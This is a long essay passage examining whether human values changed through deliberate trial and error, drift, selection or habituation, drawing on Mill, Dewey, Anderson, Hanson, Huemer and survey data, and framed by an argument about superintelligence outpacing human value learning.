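# Whether human values ever adapted by deliberate trial and error

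## The dispute, and what would count as trial and error

Value adaptation is change in what a society approves, permits or condemns after new options or conditions appear. Factory work, cheap printing and reliable contraception all gave people choices that existing rules did not cover, and the rules later changed. The term does not imply that they improved. Researchers disagree about what caused such changes. One account is that societies tried new arrangements, noticed which ones worked badly and corrected their values. The skeptical view is that past value adaptation came mostly from chance, habit and the interests of powerful people, and that people made up the explanation that societies had learned afterwards.

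The dispute matters for an argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The contrast argument, as it is convenient to call it, has five steps:

1. New technologies and institutions confront people with options that their existing values do not cover.
2. In the past, societies adjusted by learning: they tried things, saw the results, and kept or dropped them.
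3. Such learning is slow, because consequences take years to appear and people take years to absorb them.
4. Superintelligence would create new options much faster than that.
5. So a process that served us in the past would fail us during the largest change of all.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse come close to this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers AI that compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. They argue that human thought and institutional timetables would not speed up to match, so learning by "trial and error on the timescale of human lifetimes will be too slow". They focus more on institutions and decisions than on values, and they do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall. Skeptics can accept nearly all of this, but they deny step 2. If the skeptics are right, there was never much of a safeguard for speed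 to remove. What follows for AI in that case is a separate question.

### Testing values by living them

Step 2 rests on an older idea, that experience can count for or against a value much as it counts for or against a belief about nature. The best-known version is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that a society needs a variety of opinions because people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths. He thought the same reasoning applied to conduct, so there should be "different experiments of living" to let people prove the worth of a way of life in practice. Later philosophers use the phrase "experiment in living" to mean testing a conception of how to live by living it. The proposal fitted Mill's general theory of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, he held that all genuine knowledge, including ethical knowledge,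 comes from observation and experience.

Mill called customs "presumptive evidence" of what experience had taught other people, and thought they deserved some deference for that reason. He also believed they could mislead, because the experience behind a custom might have been narrow or misread, and even a sound lesson might not suit someone whose character or circumstances were unusual. His further complaint that people who follow custom merely as custom never exercise their judgment concerns character more than evidence. He expected only a few people's experiments to improve on established practice if others adopted them.

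This gives the contrast argument less support than one might hope. Mill confined his experiments to conduct that mainly concerns the person who tries it, at that person's own risk. That limit excludes slavery, child labour and the legal position of wives, which are the sort of cases people usually have in mind when they talk about moral learning. Mill was also recommending experiments, and he complained that there were so few in his own time. He thought people asked what was usual for someone of their station and never asked what they preferred.

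The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) applied the experimental idea to social morality as well as private life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he treated a value judgment as a kind of prediction that if you act in a certain way, certain consequences will follow and you will value them. The entry summarizes this roughly as "try it, you'll like it". In its example, a woman gets a stomach ache after eating ice cream and works out the cause. She considers giving ice cream up, taking pills or buying a lactose-free kind, and chooses the last. If she turns out not to like it, she has reason to think again. Dewey also regarded principles and ideals as hypotheses, which people should hold provisionally and revise when acting on them turns out badly. A sensible experimenter starts from what has worked in similar situations, so he did not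 have random trial and error in mind.

The standard objection is that this tests only means. The woman can learn from experience that one ice cream spares her the ache, but it seems that something else has to establish that the ache is bad. Dewey replied that people do not hold their ends fixed while they look for means. They want an end more or less as they discover what reaching it takes and what follows it. This is plausible as psychology, but it makes trials harder to use as evidence. If living with an arrangement alters what people prize, their approval at the end may show that the arrangement is good, or only that it has shaped their tastes to fit. Dewey would have told them to look at wider consequences and at alternatives they had not tried, which helps, but they would still be judging these with their altered tastes.

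Like Mill, Dewey was proposing a reform. He granted that long experience lay behind some old principles, but he thought the traditional morality of his day was too rigid to respond to new conditions and in practice served elites at the expense of most people. On the historical question, he at least half agreed with the skeptical view.

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, made the idea easier to check against history. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) summarises her 1991 paper, which takes Mill's own life as the model experiment. Mill's father had brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure and the absence of pain were the only good. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised that he would not, and fell into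 a long depression. Romantic poetry, especially Wordsworth's, helped him recover. Anderson reads the episode as disconfirming Bentham's theory, because a conception of the good should let a person make sense of such a crisis and find a way out of it, and Bentham's did neither for Mill.

It is a weak experiment by ordinary standards, because the only subject was also the reporter. He had started Greek at three and had worked under his father's daily supervision for most of the years since. Exhaustion would explain his collapse about as well as a false theory of the good would, although it is less clear why poetry would cure exhaustion.

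Anderson's later work moves from the solitary experimenter to whole societies. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, a lecture on work after slavery, argued that people can improve their moral principles by testing them in experiments in living, and that they are more likely to correct their biases when everyone affected helps to set up the experiment and interpret it. She gave two reasons in the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). People often regret decisions they deliberated over with great care, so careful thought is not enough, and people who have the power to impose a rule tend to judge it in their own favour. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were better off than wage workers in the North, but slaves kept escaping north, and no stream of free workers went south to ask for enslavement. Anderson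 compares the methods that counteract such bias to double-blind, placebo-controlled trials in medicine, which justify more confidence in a conclusion but do not guarantee that it is true.

The purpose of all this is clearest in a talk from a few years later, *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), in which Anderson asked how anyone can call a past change progress without assuming that our present values are right. She proposed judging the process that led to the change. If people changed their norms through learning or discovery, that is some reason to think the new norms are better. Much then depends on whether people did change their norms in that way, which is a question of fact.

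### Five tests

Deliberate trial and error means trying an arrangement on purpose, observing the results, and keeping or dropping the arrangement because of those results. This definition gives five tests. They draw partly on Mill, Dewey and Anderson, though none of them wrote this list.

1. Someone states an expectation that could fail. Parents who ban phones at dinner for a month because they think the children will talk more have such an expectation. Parents who ban them because it will "be good for the family" do not, since they could describe almost any month that way.

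2. The trial is limited or reversible. An office that lets its staff work from home on Fridays until Easter can go back. If it gives up its lease in the same week, it has made a decision and called it a trial.

3. Somebody gathers the results, and gathers them also from those who bear them. A school that moves its first lesson to ten o'clock and then asks the pupils, and the parents who now leave for work before their children do, passes. A head who asks only the teachers will find out whether the teachers like it.

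4. The verdict depends on the results. The woman who buys lactose-free ice cream passes if she would have reconsidered the pills had it tasted of chalk. A council fails if it runs a six-month pilot of a one-way street after ordering the permanent signs.

5. People keep the verdict and pass it on. An allotment society gives up on shared tools after two winters of rust and quarrels, writes down why, and shows the note to new members. In a student house the same cleaning rota collapses every third year, because everyone who remembers the last attempt has graduated.

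Societies quite often keep a judgment after forgetting the reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical people who ate some food shortly before a natural disaster, concluded that the gods were angry and declared the food taboo. Their descendants may go on avoiding it long after they have forgotten why, and without the reason they are in no position to re-examine the taboo.

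Part of the dispute is how strictly to apply the tests. If a case must pass all five in full, the skeptics may win by definition, since few households would qualify, let alone nations. If it is enough that people noticed something and later changed their minds, the optimists win just as easily. It seems better to ask which tests a case passes and how much its failures matter. An unwritten expectation is a fairly small defect. A verdict that would have been the same whatever happened rules a case out, because the trial had no influence on it, however carefully someone collected the results.

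### Deliberate, learned, reliable

People who ask whether societies "learned from experience" may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether the change was deliberate, meaning that somebody tried something on purpose to see how it would go. The second is whether anyone learned, which requires only that experience of the results changed someone's mind, rightly or wrongly. In this sense, the people with the food taboo learned something false. The third is whether the process was reliable, meaning that it tended to produce better values by a stated standard, whether or not anyone intended it to.

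A process can be reliable without being deliberate. Suppose customers avoid cafés that have made them ill, and new owners copy the habits of the cafés that are still open. After thirty years the kitchens on that street will be cleaner, and the cooks will disapprove of colleagues who do not wash their hands. Judged by the customers' health, the process works, even if no one ran a trial or knew why some cafés survived. This process is selection, in which some values spread because the people or groups that hold them last longer, grow faster or attract more imitators.

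In the reverse case, a man with a cold tries onion syrup. He expects to be well within a week, limits the trial to that week, keeps a diary of his symptoms, and would drop the syrup if he stayed ill. He recovers and tells his sister. His trial passes all five tests. But most colds clear up by themselves, so he would have reached the same conclusion about any harmless drink. He needed a comparison with people who took no syrup, which is why Anderson's analogy with placebo-controlled trials matters. Societies can rarely make such a comparison, because there is seldom a nearly identical society that did not make the change.

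Judging reliability also requires a standard, which is easy to find for cafés and hard to find for attitudes to divorce. If "better" means "more like our own attitudes", every process that led to those attitudes will look reliable. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson takes moral principles to be those that everyone could accept living under, and she regards what people can accept as partly an empirical matter. This does not remove the difficulty, because people can come to accept a lot by getting used to it. Still, one can state such a standard before looking at a case, and a critic who prefers another, such as health or reported happiness, can run the same check with that.

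Keeping the three questions apart also shows how much the skeptics have to establish. A version of the contrast argument could be made without assuming deliberation, since rapid change might outrun a blind process that had tended to improve values over generations. To answer that version, skeptics would have to show not only that nobody planned the changes, but that the changes did not generally tend to improve values.

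### Who does the learning

In Anderson's reading of Mill, the learner is a single person, the son, who suffered the experiment his father set up and drew the conclusion from it. A movement can also learn. *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a post on a University of Bath blog, describes a lecture in which Anderson considers how social movements challenge norms by establishing new ways of living that bear out their moral claims. Members of a movement can share an expectation, compare their experiences and report to outsiders, but they often lack the power to change the rules for everyone else.

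Governments have that power, and they can collect figures and repeal laws, but the people who read the results are seldom the people who live with them. The industrialist Robert Owen, who ran the Scottish mill village of New Lanark in the early nineteenth century, was in much the same position. He called the village an experiment, and by Schliesser's account he meant a test of his principles of education and management, which he thought it had proved for all times and places. He published no protocols or data. He wanted an orderly and productive workforce, and he proposed to extend his principles to the nation from the top down. Schliesser contrasts this with the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, who in 2015 described experiments in living as collective and continuous, with new arrangements coming from a diverse population and competing over time. Owen's experiment was also collective, but he was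 the one who learned from it, whereas everyone learns from the experiments Muldoon describes.

A whole society is the hardest case, because no single person holds the expectation or judges the result. Many couples have moved in together to find out whether they should marry. Each couple ran a deliberate trial, often quite a good one by the five tests, but they were testing each other. Nobody set out to discover whether a country does well when unmarried couples live together. Approval still followed in many countries, but it is hard to see how that change was deliberate on the country's part.

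The question of whether values ever changed deliberately is almost trivial if it means that somebody tried something on purpose, which has always happened, or that a whole society had a single purpose, which has hardly ever happened. It is more worth investigating whether some people tried a new way of living and others adopted or rejected it because they saw how it went. Mill's picture of a few innovators and a public that might learn from them has this form. Evidence that the innovators were experimenting doesn't show that the public was learning, because people may copy even an honest experiment only because it is fashionable.

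### What would tell learning from its rivals

Drift is change produced by chance in who copies whom, with no tendency to favour better values. Under drift, communities that start out alike and have similar experiences should grow different over time, and an arrangement's results should not predict whether it spreads. Drift is a poor explanation if communities with little contact reach the same conclusion after the same bad experience.

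Habituation is growing acceptance of something because it has become familiar or established, whatever its effects. Arrangements that worked badly help distinguish habituation from learning, because people who are learning should turn against them as the damage mounts, while people who are getting used to them should mind them less every year. Arrangements that worked well are nearly useless as evidence, since approval would rise under either explanation.

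Interest-driven change happens because it benefits people with the power to bring it about. The best clue is probably whether values moved when news of the results came in or when the gains and the balance of power shifted. Cases of people changing sides against their own interests are also useful evidence. Public statements of reasons count for less, because powerful people have a motive to present a convenient change as a lesson. A private letter that cites results before the decision is better evidence than a speech that cites them afterwards.

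Self-interest and learning can both explain the same change. A factory owner might shorten the working day because he expects to profit from it. If he then counts the output honestly, asks his workers how they are, and keeps the shorter day because of what he finds, he has also learned from the trial.

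## Drift and selection: change that nobody directs

Drift is the simplest rival to learning, because it needs only copying and chance. Suppose that a share p of a population of N people hold some value. A new generation of the same size takes their place, and each newcomer adopts the value of one person from the old generation, picked at random. On average the share stays at p, but in any one generation it will miss by some amount, and the typical size of the miss (its standard deviation) is

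√(p(1 − p)/N).

If half the people hold the value, this comes to five percentage points in a village of 100 and 0.05 points in a city of a million. The next generation copies from the new mix, so a share that has drifted has no tendency to return. The exact rules of copying matter little. *Neutral evolution* (2011), a paper on language change, starts from a speaker who remembers N occasions on which people expressed some meaning. Each time she expresses it herself, she overwrites one of those memories at random, and her habits drift as well.

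Some parts of culture do seem to behave like this. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, gave newcomers a small chance of inventing something instead of copying, and ran the model for 1,000 time steps. A few variants became enormously popular and most stayed rare. They found the same lopsided pattern in the first names of 6.3 million Americans, in the motifs on Neolithic pottery from a valley near Bonn, and in the patents that later patents cite. The model also gave them a prediction. The 1990 US census sample contained 4,275 female names and 1,219 male ones, and from that ratio they calculated that the curve for female names should be steeper by 0.13. In separate data on babies' names, decade by decade, the difference was 0.14. (In the census itself it was 0.20, which is less impressive.)

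A good fit of this kind is weak evidence that chance was the cause. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) points out that researchers must also show that other kinds of copying, in which people prefer some variants, would have left a different pattern. Bentley and colleagues recommend the model partly as a null hypothesis for researchers to try to reject, and the basic version is easy to reject for moral values.

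Suppose that American approval of same-sex relations rose from roughly 20% in 1990 to 60% in 2020. For chance to produce a change that large even one time in twenty, 40 points would have to be about two standard deviations, so the standard deviation would have to be 20 points. Putting p = 0.2 into the formula gives 0.2 × 0.8/N = 0.2², so N = 4. Thirty years is roughly one generation, so effectively the whole country would have had to copy its view from four people. If everyone copied afresh each year instead, N would still be only about 105 for the same spread after thirty rounds.

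So Americans did not reach their present view by each copying a random neighbour, but they might have reached it by imitating a few prominent people. N in the formula is the effective population size, which can be far smaller than the headcount; *Random copying in space* (2011) traces this idea back to early population genetics. If two hundred million adults took their opinions from a handful of television presenters, a chance shift in the presenters' views could change the country's. We would then expect countries with other presenters to have moved in other directions, which we can check.

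### Why a random walk looks like progress

The impression of moral progress is weak evidence by itself. In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) recalls an argument between two characters from one of his earlier dialogues. Obert points to democracy, free speech and the end of slavery as proof that morality has advanced. Subhan answers that anyone who measures progress by how far views differ from their own will also see progress in a random walk.

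In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel models a culture's values as twenty-six parameters, A to Z, each between −1 and +1. One society might value racial egalitarianism at +0.8 and another at −0.3. Under what he calls the Random Walk Theory, the parameters shift at random, and there is no real moral progress, only the values people happen to hold after a given number of shifts.

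If each parameter moves randomly up or down by 0.05 per generation, with no limits at either end, its typical distance from its starting point after t generations is 0.05 × √t, because the squares of independent steps add up. The same formula works backwards, so each parameter was typically 0.5 away from today's value a hundred generations ago, 0.25 away twenty-five generations ago and 0.1 away four generations ago. A historian who judged past societies by present values would therefore see a long approach to those values that sped up towards the end, whatever the values happened to be.

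The illusion is more convincing with many parameters. A single parameter wanders so erratically that it often moves away from today's value for centuries. With twenty-six, most of the random movements average out, so the overall distance from today's values typically strays from its expected course by about 14%, compared with about 75% for a single parameter.

One reply is that people do not consider themselves the peak of morality. Yudkowsky can imagine a later civilisation that counts chimpanzees as people and condemns ours for how it treated them. He grants that this proves nothing, since he might be extrapolating a trend that never existed. He asks for evidence of direction that does not depend on judging past values by present ones, and for an explanation of how people who lacked a moral ideal came to have it.

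Schwitzgebel suggests that if history tends towards better values, societies that reach certain values should seldom abandon them, or should soon return to them. Societies that start far from those values should move towards them on the whole, with setbacks. A random walk has neither feature. Nobody has done the survey he proposes, of many cultures over centuries or millennia, and he admits that it would be hard to do well. One of his readers pointed out that a random walk with momentum, in which a culture that has started moving one way tends to continue, would also show long trends. Schwitzgebel agreed, and said that this was why he would rather compare cultures with one another than follow one culture through time. Momentum can produce a long trend in a single country, but it would not make separate countries tend to move in the same direction.

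### One direction in many countries

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer gave three reasons why the change in values does not look like a random walk. Attitudes to slavery, war, torture, women's suffrage and much else all moved in ways that fit one coherent outlook, kept moving in the same direction for centuries, and did so in nearly every society. He calls this outlook liberalism, meaning the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. He explains the change by moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. He thinks people have some ability to recognise these truths, and that liberalism is approximately what they are recognising.

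Huemer shows why local explanations are unsatisfying. Lincoln freed most American slaves to help win a war, which partly explains abolition in the United States. But slavery is now illegal in every country, and it would be odd if each had happened to have a similar leader. An economic explanation, that industry made slavery unprofitable, might cover every country. But votes for women and the decline of torture would still need separate explanations, and it would have to be luck that all these changes went in the same direction.

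Stating a standard in advance, as he does, removes only part of the endpoint problem, because a present-day liberal chose both the standard and the list of issues. The acceleration he sees over the last two centuries is also what one would expect from a random walk viewed from its end. He answers the charge of arbitrary choice by arguing that liberalism is coherent, unlike "schliberalism", an invented creed on which fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and breaking promises is permissible. But if the issues are connected, attitudes to them may also change together. The changes on slavery, segregation and women's suffrage are weaker evidence as a group if one shift in how people thought about equality caused all three.

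The same worry applies to countries. If twenty societies move independently, and each is equally likely to go either way, all twenty will go the same way by chance about twice in a million tries. Three such societies will do so one time in four. The strength of Huemer's third reason therefore depends on how many societies moved independently, which a count of countries does not show.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied to Huemer in *Testing Moral Progress*. He asked what else would be true if the world were learning, and proposed three tests.

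The pace of moral change should follow the pace at which people get relevant experience or do relevant thinking. If values have changed much faster lately, there should also have been much more experience or thinking. That seems likely, since many more people live, read and argue now than in 1700.

People who know what others believe should learn mostly from each other, because the rest of the world has so much more experience than they do. Learning might then explain the world's average opinion, but not most of the differences between countries. This is more awkward for Huemer, since those differences are large.

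The last test is whether values change in a predictable direction. Rational learners cannot foresee which way they will next change their minds. If you knew that next year's evidence would turn you against capital punishment, you would already have a reason to oppose it. Ideal learning therefore produces a random walk in expectations, and the steady trends that Huemer reports count against it. But this argument only excludes ideal learners. Where a few people investigate and the rest copy their elders, a single discovery can take many generations to spread, producing a steady trend. A random walk, if someone found one, would not show that values drifted without anyone learning, because ideal learning produces one too.

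Hanson's own explanation is wealth. One of the main differences in values between nations correlates closely with average income. As countries get richer, they take on more of the values common in rich countries, and those that get rich unusually fast change unusually fast. Hanson thinks wealth mostly influences values rather than the reverse, but that is open to dispute. *Cultures and Persons* reports an analysis of 49 nations by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who found influence in both directions: wealth predicted later growth in "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group, and these values predicted later growth in wealth. Either way, a trend that follows income is not drift. It may or may not be learning, since people who no longer fear hunger could be discovering something or could just be free to have different preferences.

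Hanson also wrote that "what we've seen is change, not convergence," but he cited no figures. Jackson and Medvedev later published some in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024). They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions about values that the World Values Survey has asked since 1981. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether obedience is important in a child.

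Some of this came from countries moving in opposite directions. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest round, the figures were 18% and 49%. Other countries moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, which widened the gap between them by half.

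This weakens Huemer's claim that societies are converging more than it weakens his claim that they share a direction. The evidence on direction is also mixed. According to *Cultures and Persons*, emancipative values rose in almost every nation that Welzel sampled, but Jackson and Medvedev found them roughly stable across Asian and African countries on the seven questions where differences between countries grew most. Huemer could fairly say that forty years is short by his standards, and that the divergence slowed. Among the 33 countries with data from each of three decades, differences grew between the 1990s and the 2000s but did not grow significantly after that. He could add that pollsters have little reason to ask whether slavery is justifiable, so the data will tend to omit issues on which the world already agrees.

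The survey doesn't support drift either. Separate countries that copied at random would grow apart in no particular pattern, but the survey shows a good deal of pattern. Countries with similar incomes hold similar values, and this was the strongest association in every round. Neighbours have also become more alike, with the association between distance and difference in values rising from 0.16 to 0.35. This makes it hard to treat the 76 countries as independent cases. If they behave more like five regional blocs, all five would move the same way by chance one time in sixteen.

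The shared influence could plausibly have spread through imitation and through schools. In *Why Modernist Value Changes?* Hanson argues that a few societies looked like clear winners in the modern era, so the rest of the world copied whatever parts of their culture it credited for the success. He considers this the clearest cause of an overall direction in cultural change. On schools, LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes a study by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70% of the countries, people with more education held values significantly closer to those of Americans. Their values were not closer to those of people in China, Russia or India, and income and social status did not show the same association. Muthukrishna's explanation is that school systems everywhere still reflect their Western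 origins. Perhaps education instead helps people see moral truths that Western countries happened to see early, but Muthukrishna's explanation seems at least as likely, since it would also account for why more educated people resemble Americans in particular.

### Practices that work though nobody knows why

A process that nobody directs need not be random. Selection can make practices very good without anyone understanding them.

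Bitter manioc, a South American root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. Joseph Henrich describes in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the solids from the liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but the remaining poison causes harm over years. A cook who skipped the slow steps would save hours of work every day and notice nothing wrong, so deliberate trial and error would lead her to the worse method.

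*On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (Nunn, 2022) gives similar cases. Cooks in much of Latin America boiled maize with limestone or ash long before anyone knew that this prevents pellagra, a disease caused by lack of niacin. The Naskapi of eastern Canada decided where to hunt by reading the cracks in a burnt shoulder blade, so the caribou could not learn where to expect them. Such lists call for a little caution, because people collect the traditions that turned out to be clever and leave out harmful ones such as bloodletting, which lasted for centuries. A study of 4,578 meat recipes from 36 countries, which Nunn also cites, is better evidence because it covered both harmless and useful habits. In those recipes, cooks generally used spices in ways that made the most of their power to kill microbes.

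Maxime Derex and colleagues produced the effect in a laboratory in 2019, using fourteen chains of five volunteers. Each volunteer had five attempts to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by sliding four weights along its spokes. The next volunteer in the chain then received the last two settings and their speeds. The wheels became faster along the chains, but the later volunteers were no better than the first at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In fourteen more chains, people also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this did not make the wheels noticeably faster. Most of the theories dealt with only one of the two things that affected the wheel's speed, and people who inherited such a theory explored less.

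The experiment separates learning from understanding, but the learning was deliberate. Every volunteer wanted a faster wheel, tried something, read the clock and kept what worked. Their trials did fairly well on the five tests. Unlike moral reformers, the volunteers could see within seconds how well they had done, and everyone agreed that a faster wheel was better.

Nunn sets out a simple model of when copying pays. Each generation must choose between two actions, and the right one depends on conditions that nobody can see for free. The right action earns β and the wrong one loses β. Some people, the traditionalists, copy a random member of the previous generation. The others pay a cost κ to find out what the conditions are. With probability Δ per generation, chance sets the conditions anew. The two groups do equally well when the share of traditionalists is

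x* = (κ − βΔ)/(κ(1 − Δ)).

If being right adds 10 to a person's payoff and finding out what is right subtracts 2, 79% of people will be traditionalists when conditions change on average once every 20 generations. The share falls to 56% when they change once every ten generations. It falls to zero when they change once every five, because the older generation's knowledge goes out of date too quickly to be worth copying.

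Nunn concludes that relying on tradition can be an effective strategy, and for the individual it can be. But in the model, it leaves society as a whole no better off. Since the two groups do equally well, everybody averages β − κ, the same as if they had all checked for themselves. Copying saves effort, but each additional copier makes inherited habits a bit more out of date. For traditions to raise the average above β − κ, people have to improve on what they inherit, as the volunteers did with the wheel.

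Some evidence suggests that culture has followed environmental conditions on a large scale. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, found support for the prediction that societies whose ancestors lived in different environments would differ more culturally. Random copying by itself gives no reason to expect this pattern. However, peoples in different environments have often also lived far apart, and distance alone would let them drift apart culturally.

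### From recipes to morals

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an economist and political philosopher, applied this reasoning to moral rules. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) he argued that rules about property, honesty and contracts spread because the groups that kept them prospered, grew and drew in outsiders. Most members could not have said what the rules were for. They obeyed from habit or because they thought a god required it. Such a rule may reflect more experience than any reformer could survey, and Hayek thought people should be slow to discard one just because they cannot see its point. Mill similarly treated custom as presumptive evidence, but he wanted people to go on and test it.

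Hanno Sauer, a philosopher at Utrecht University, goes further. In *Moral Teleology* (2023) he argues that, given suitable institutions, some social mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement, and that this requires no hidden purpose in history. If he is right, step 2 of the contrast argument could be wrong about what people were doing but still roughly right about how things turned out.

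### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson accepts that undirected selection once kept cultures in working order, but thinks it no longer does. He calls this problem "cultural drift", a term that covers far more than random copying. It includes change that activists bring about on purpose, as long as they are aiming at something other than what helps a culture last. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview, he calls the term tentative and says he is looking for a better one.

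He distinguishes things that people can vary by themselves from things that a whole community has to share. A firm can try a new accounting program in one department and spread it if it works. It cannot easily let each department have its own rules on what to document, so such rules compete only when firms do. On this view, marriage norms, the status of work and attitudes to having children are like the rules on documents. Large modern societies produce more data about the things that vary within them, and technology and business practice improve quickly. But because there are fewer societies to compare, there is less data about what everyone in a society shares.

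For selection among whole cultures to work, Hanson says, there must be enough of them, and bad norms must cost them enough. Conditions must not change too fast, and neither must the cultures. He compares it to driving, where a car stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer quickly enough for its speed and for the bends. His account of how the four conditions have changed is roughly this:

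| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities | One or two hundred nations, with a single elite culture across them |
| Cost of bad norms | A weakened village could die out or be absorbed by its neighbours | Cultures rarely die; differences in birth rates take centuries to tell |
| World economy doubles | In about 1,000 years | In under 20 years |
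| Attitude to inherited customs | Keep them | Admire those who change them, youth movements especially |

He sees falling birth rates as the main symptom. His rough guess is that population, then the economy, then innovation will decline, somewhat as in the fall of Rome, and that fast-growing, insular groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) will eventually inherit the world.

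If this is right, it changes the date in the contrast argument. On Hanson's account, change was already too fast for the blind process to keep up with by the early twentieth century, and AI was not the cause.

The weakest part is the left-hand column, where Hanson asserts that selection among villages was strong in 1700. He is surely right that many villages were close to ruin, but selection requires that the villages with worse norms were the ones that failed. If hail, plague and passing armies determined which villages survived, a high death rate would mostly have added noise. Hanson gives no figures that would separate selection from chance, and it is hard to think where they would come from.

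Hanson may also underrate imitation. Selection can work without anyone dying if people in one society see another doing better and copy it, and Hanson himself says the world did this with its "winner culture". Imitation can spread a norm in decades, but people copy helpful and unhelpful practices together. A government that wants another country's railways may also adopt its school timetable and its views on divorce, and no one will be able to tell from the outcome which of them helped.

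The growing differences between countries seem to count against Hanson's view on variety. In *World Value Drift*, he called them mildly good news but still thought variety was far too low. He expected elites everywhere to be closer to the rich Western trend, and other people to follow them in time. White and Muthukrishna's findings on education fit his expectation about elites. But White stressed that highly educated people around the world still differ a great deal, so "monoculture" seems too strong.

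Other critics dispute the predictions. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, the interviewer accepts much of the diagnosis but doubts that a smaller population would stop innovating. The essay quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, who think scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics.

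*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post about a talk Hanson gave in 2024, raises the objection that matters most for moral learning. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, the post argues, selection has worked just as it should. Hanson asks people to look at culture from the outside, yet what he fears losing, such as open inquiry and liberality, is valued by people inside this culture, so it is unclear from whose point of view there is a problem. Hanson replied that he did mean the point of view of people inside the culture. They value things that would disappear with it, as a Roman might have wanted to stop the Christians from taking over, and looking from the outside lets them see the threat. This is a fair reply, but it gives up any suggestion that selection identifies which values are worth keeping.

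### Survival and moral correctness

Hayek wrote in *The Fatal Conceit* that he did not claim the traditions that win out are necessarily good, any more than cockroaches have moral value because they have lasted so long. At most, selection reliably favors norms that help groups survive, grow or attract imitators. Whether it is also reliable by a moral standard depends on how often those norms are morally good.

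Selection and moral progress sometimes coincide. One of Schwitzgebel's readers suggested that larger groups of cooperating people outcompete smaller ones, so loyalty spreads from the clan to the nation and perhaps to humanity, and each stage looks narrow-minded from the next. Schwitzgebel replied that formal models of this exist and that it could work under certain assumptions. Another reader proposed that injustice loses out because it is dysfunctional, since a society that keeps most of its people ignorant falls behind once production needs a large educated class. If so, better treatment of workers and women might have spread for reasons that had little to do with conscience. But as this reader acknowledged, the same argument implies that violence and slavery served societies well enough when power came from muscle. It also implies that injustice could return if conditions changed back.

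Selection should have worked best in the centuries that Hanson describes as healthy, when there were many cultures, strong pressure and plenty of time. Those cultures may have been well adapted, but slavery and serfdom were common among them, and conquest was a source of pride. That is a poor result by Anderson's standard of principles that everyone could accept living under.

Selection tends to remove a norm when the people who suffer from it can leave, or when their suffering weakens the whole group. The cafés in the earlier example became cleaner because customers who fell ill could eat somewhere else, and the owner lost their business. But a serf could not take his labour to a better village, and the harm to a raided tribe did not weaken the raiders, so a community could do well for a thousand years with norms like these.

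## Habituation: accepting what has become normal

After centuries of serfdom, people may have accepted it simply because they were used to it, without having learned anything in its favour. At the time, habituation is hard to distinguish from learning, because in both cases people stop objecting and can usually give a reason for accepting the practice.

To tell whether people accept an arrangement only because they are used to it, it helps to ask whether they would have accepted the opposite just as readily. If a works canteen moves lunch from twelve to half past, workers stop complaining within a few weeks, and they would have stopped as soon if lunch had moved to half past eleven. If the canteen starts serving raw potatoes, they will keep complaining for as long as it does so.

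If people accept opposite arrangements equally, that counts against learning only if one arrangement is worse. British drivers are content to drive on the left and French drivers on the right, and neither group is making a mistake. Most of the evidence is also indirect, because the question concerns something that usually did not happen. *How long do policy changes matter*, a post about a paper on the persistence of policies, reports very similar results for policies of different political orientations. If policies lasted because people found that they worked, it would be a little surprising for both sides' policies to do equally well. But policies also last because nobody gets round to repealing them, so this is weak evidence about approval.

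In a laboratory, researchers can test directly whether people prefer whatever is already in place. They describe the same options to several groups and tell each group that a different one is in place. This preference is called status quo bias. According to Xiao, Lam and colleagues, who repeated some of the classic work, Samuelson and Zeckhauser first demonstrated it in controlled experiments in 1988, partly with hypothetical decisions.

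### Approval that rises within days

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, looked for something similar outside the laboratory. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), she compared people's responses just before and just after three changes took effect. The changes were already public knowledge before then, so the main difference afterward was that they were in effect.

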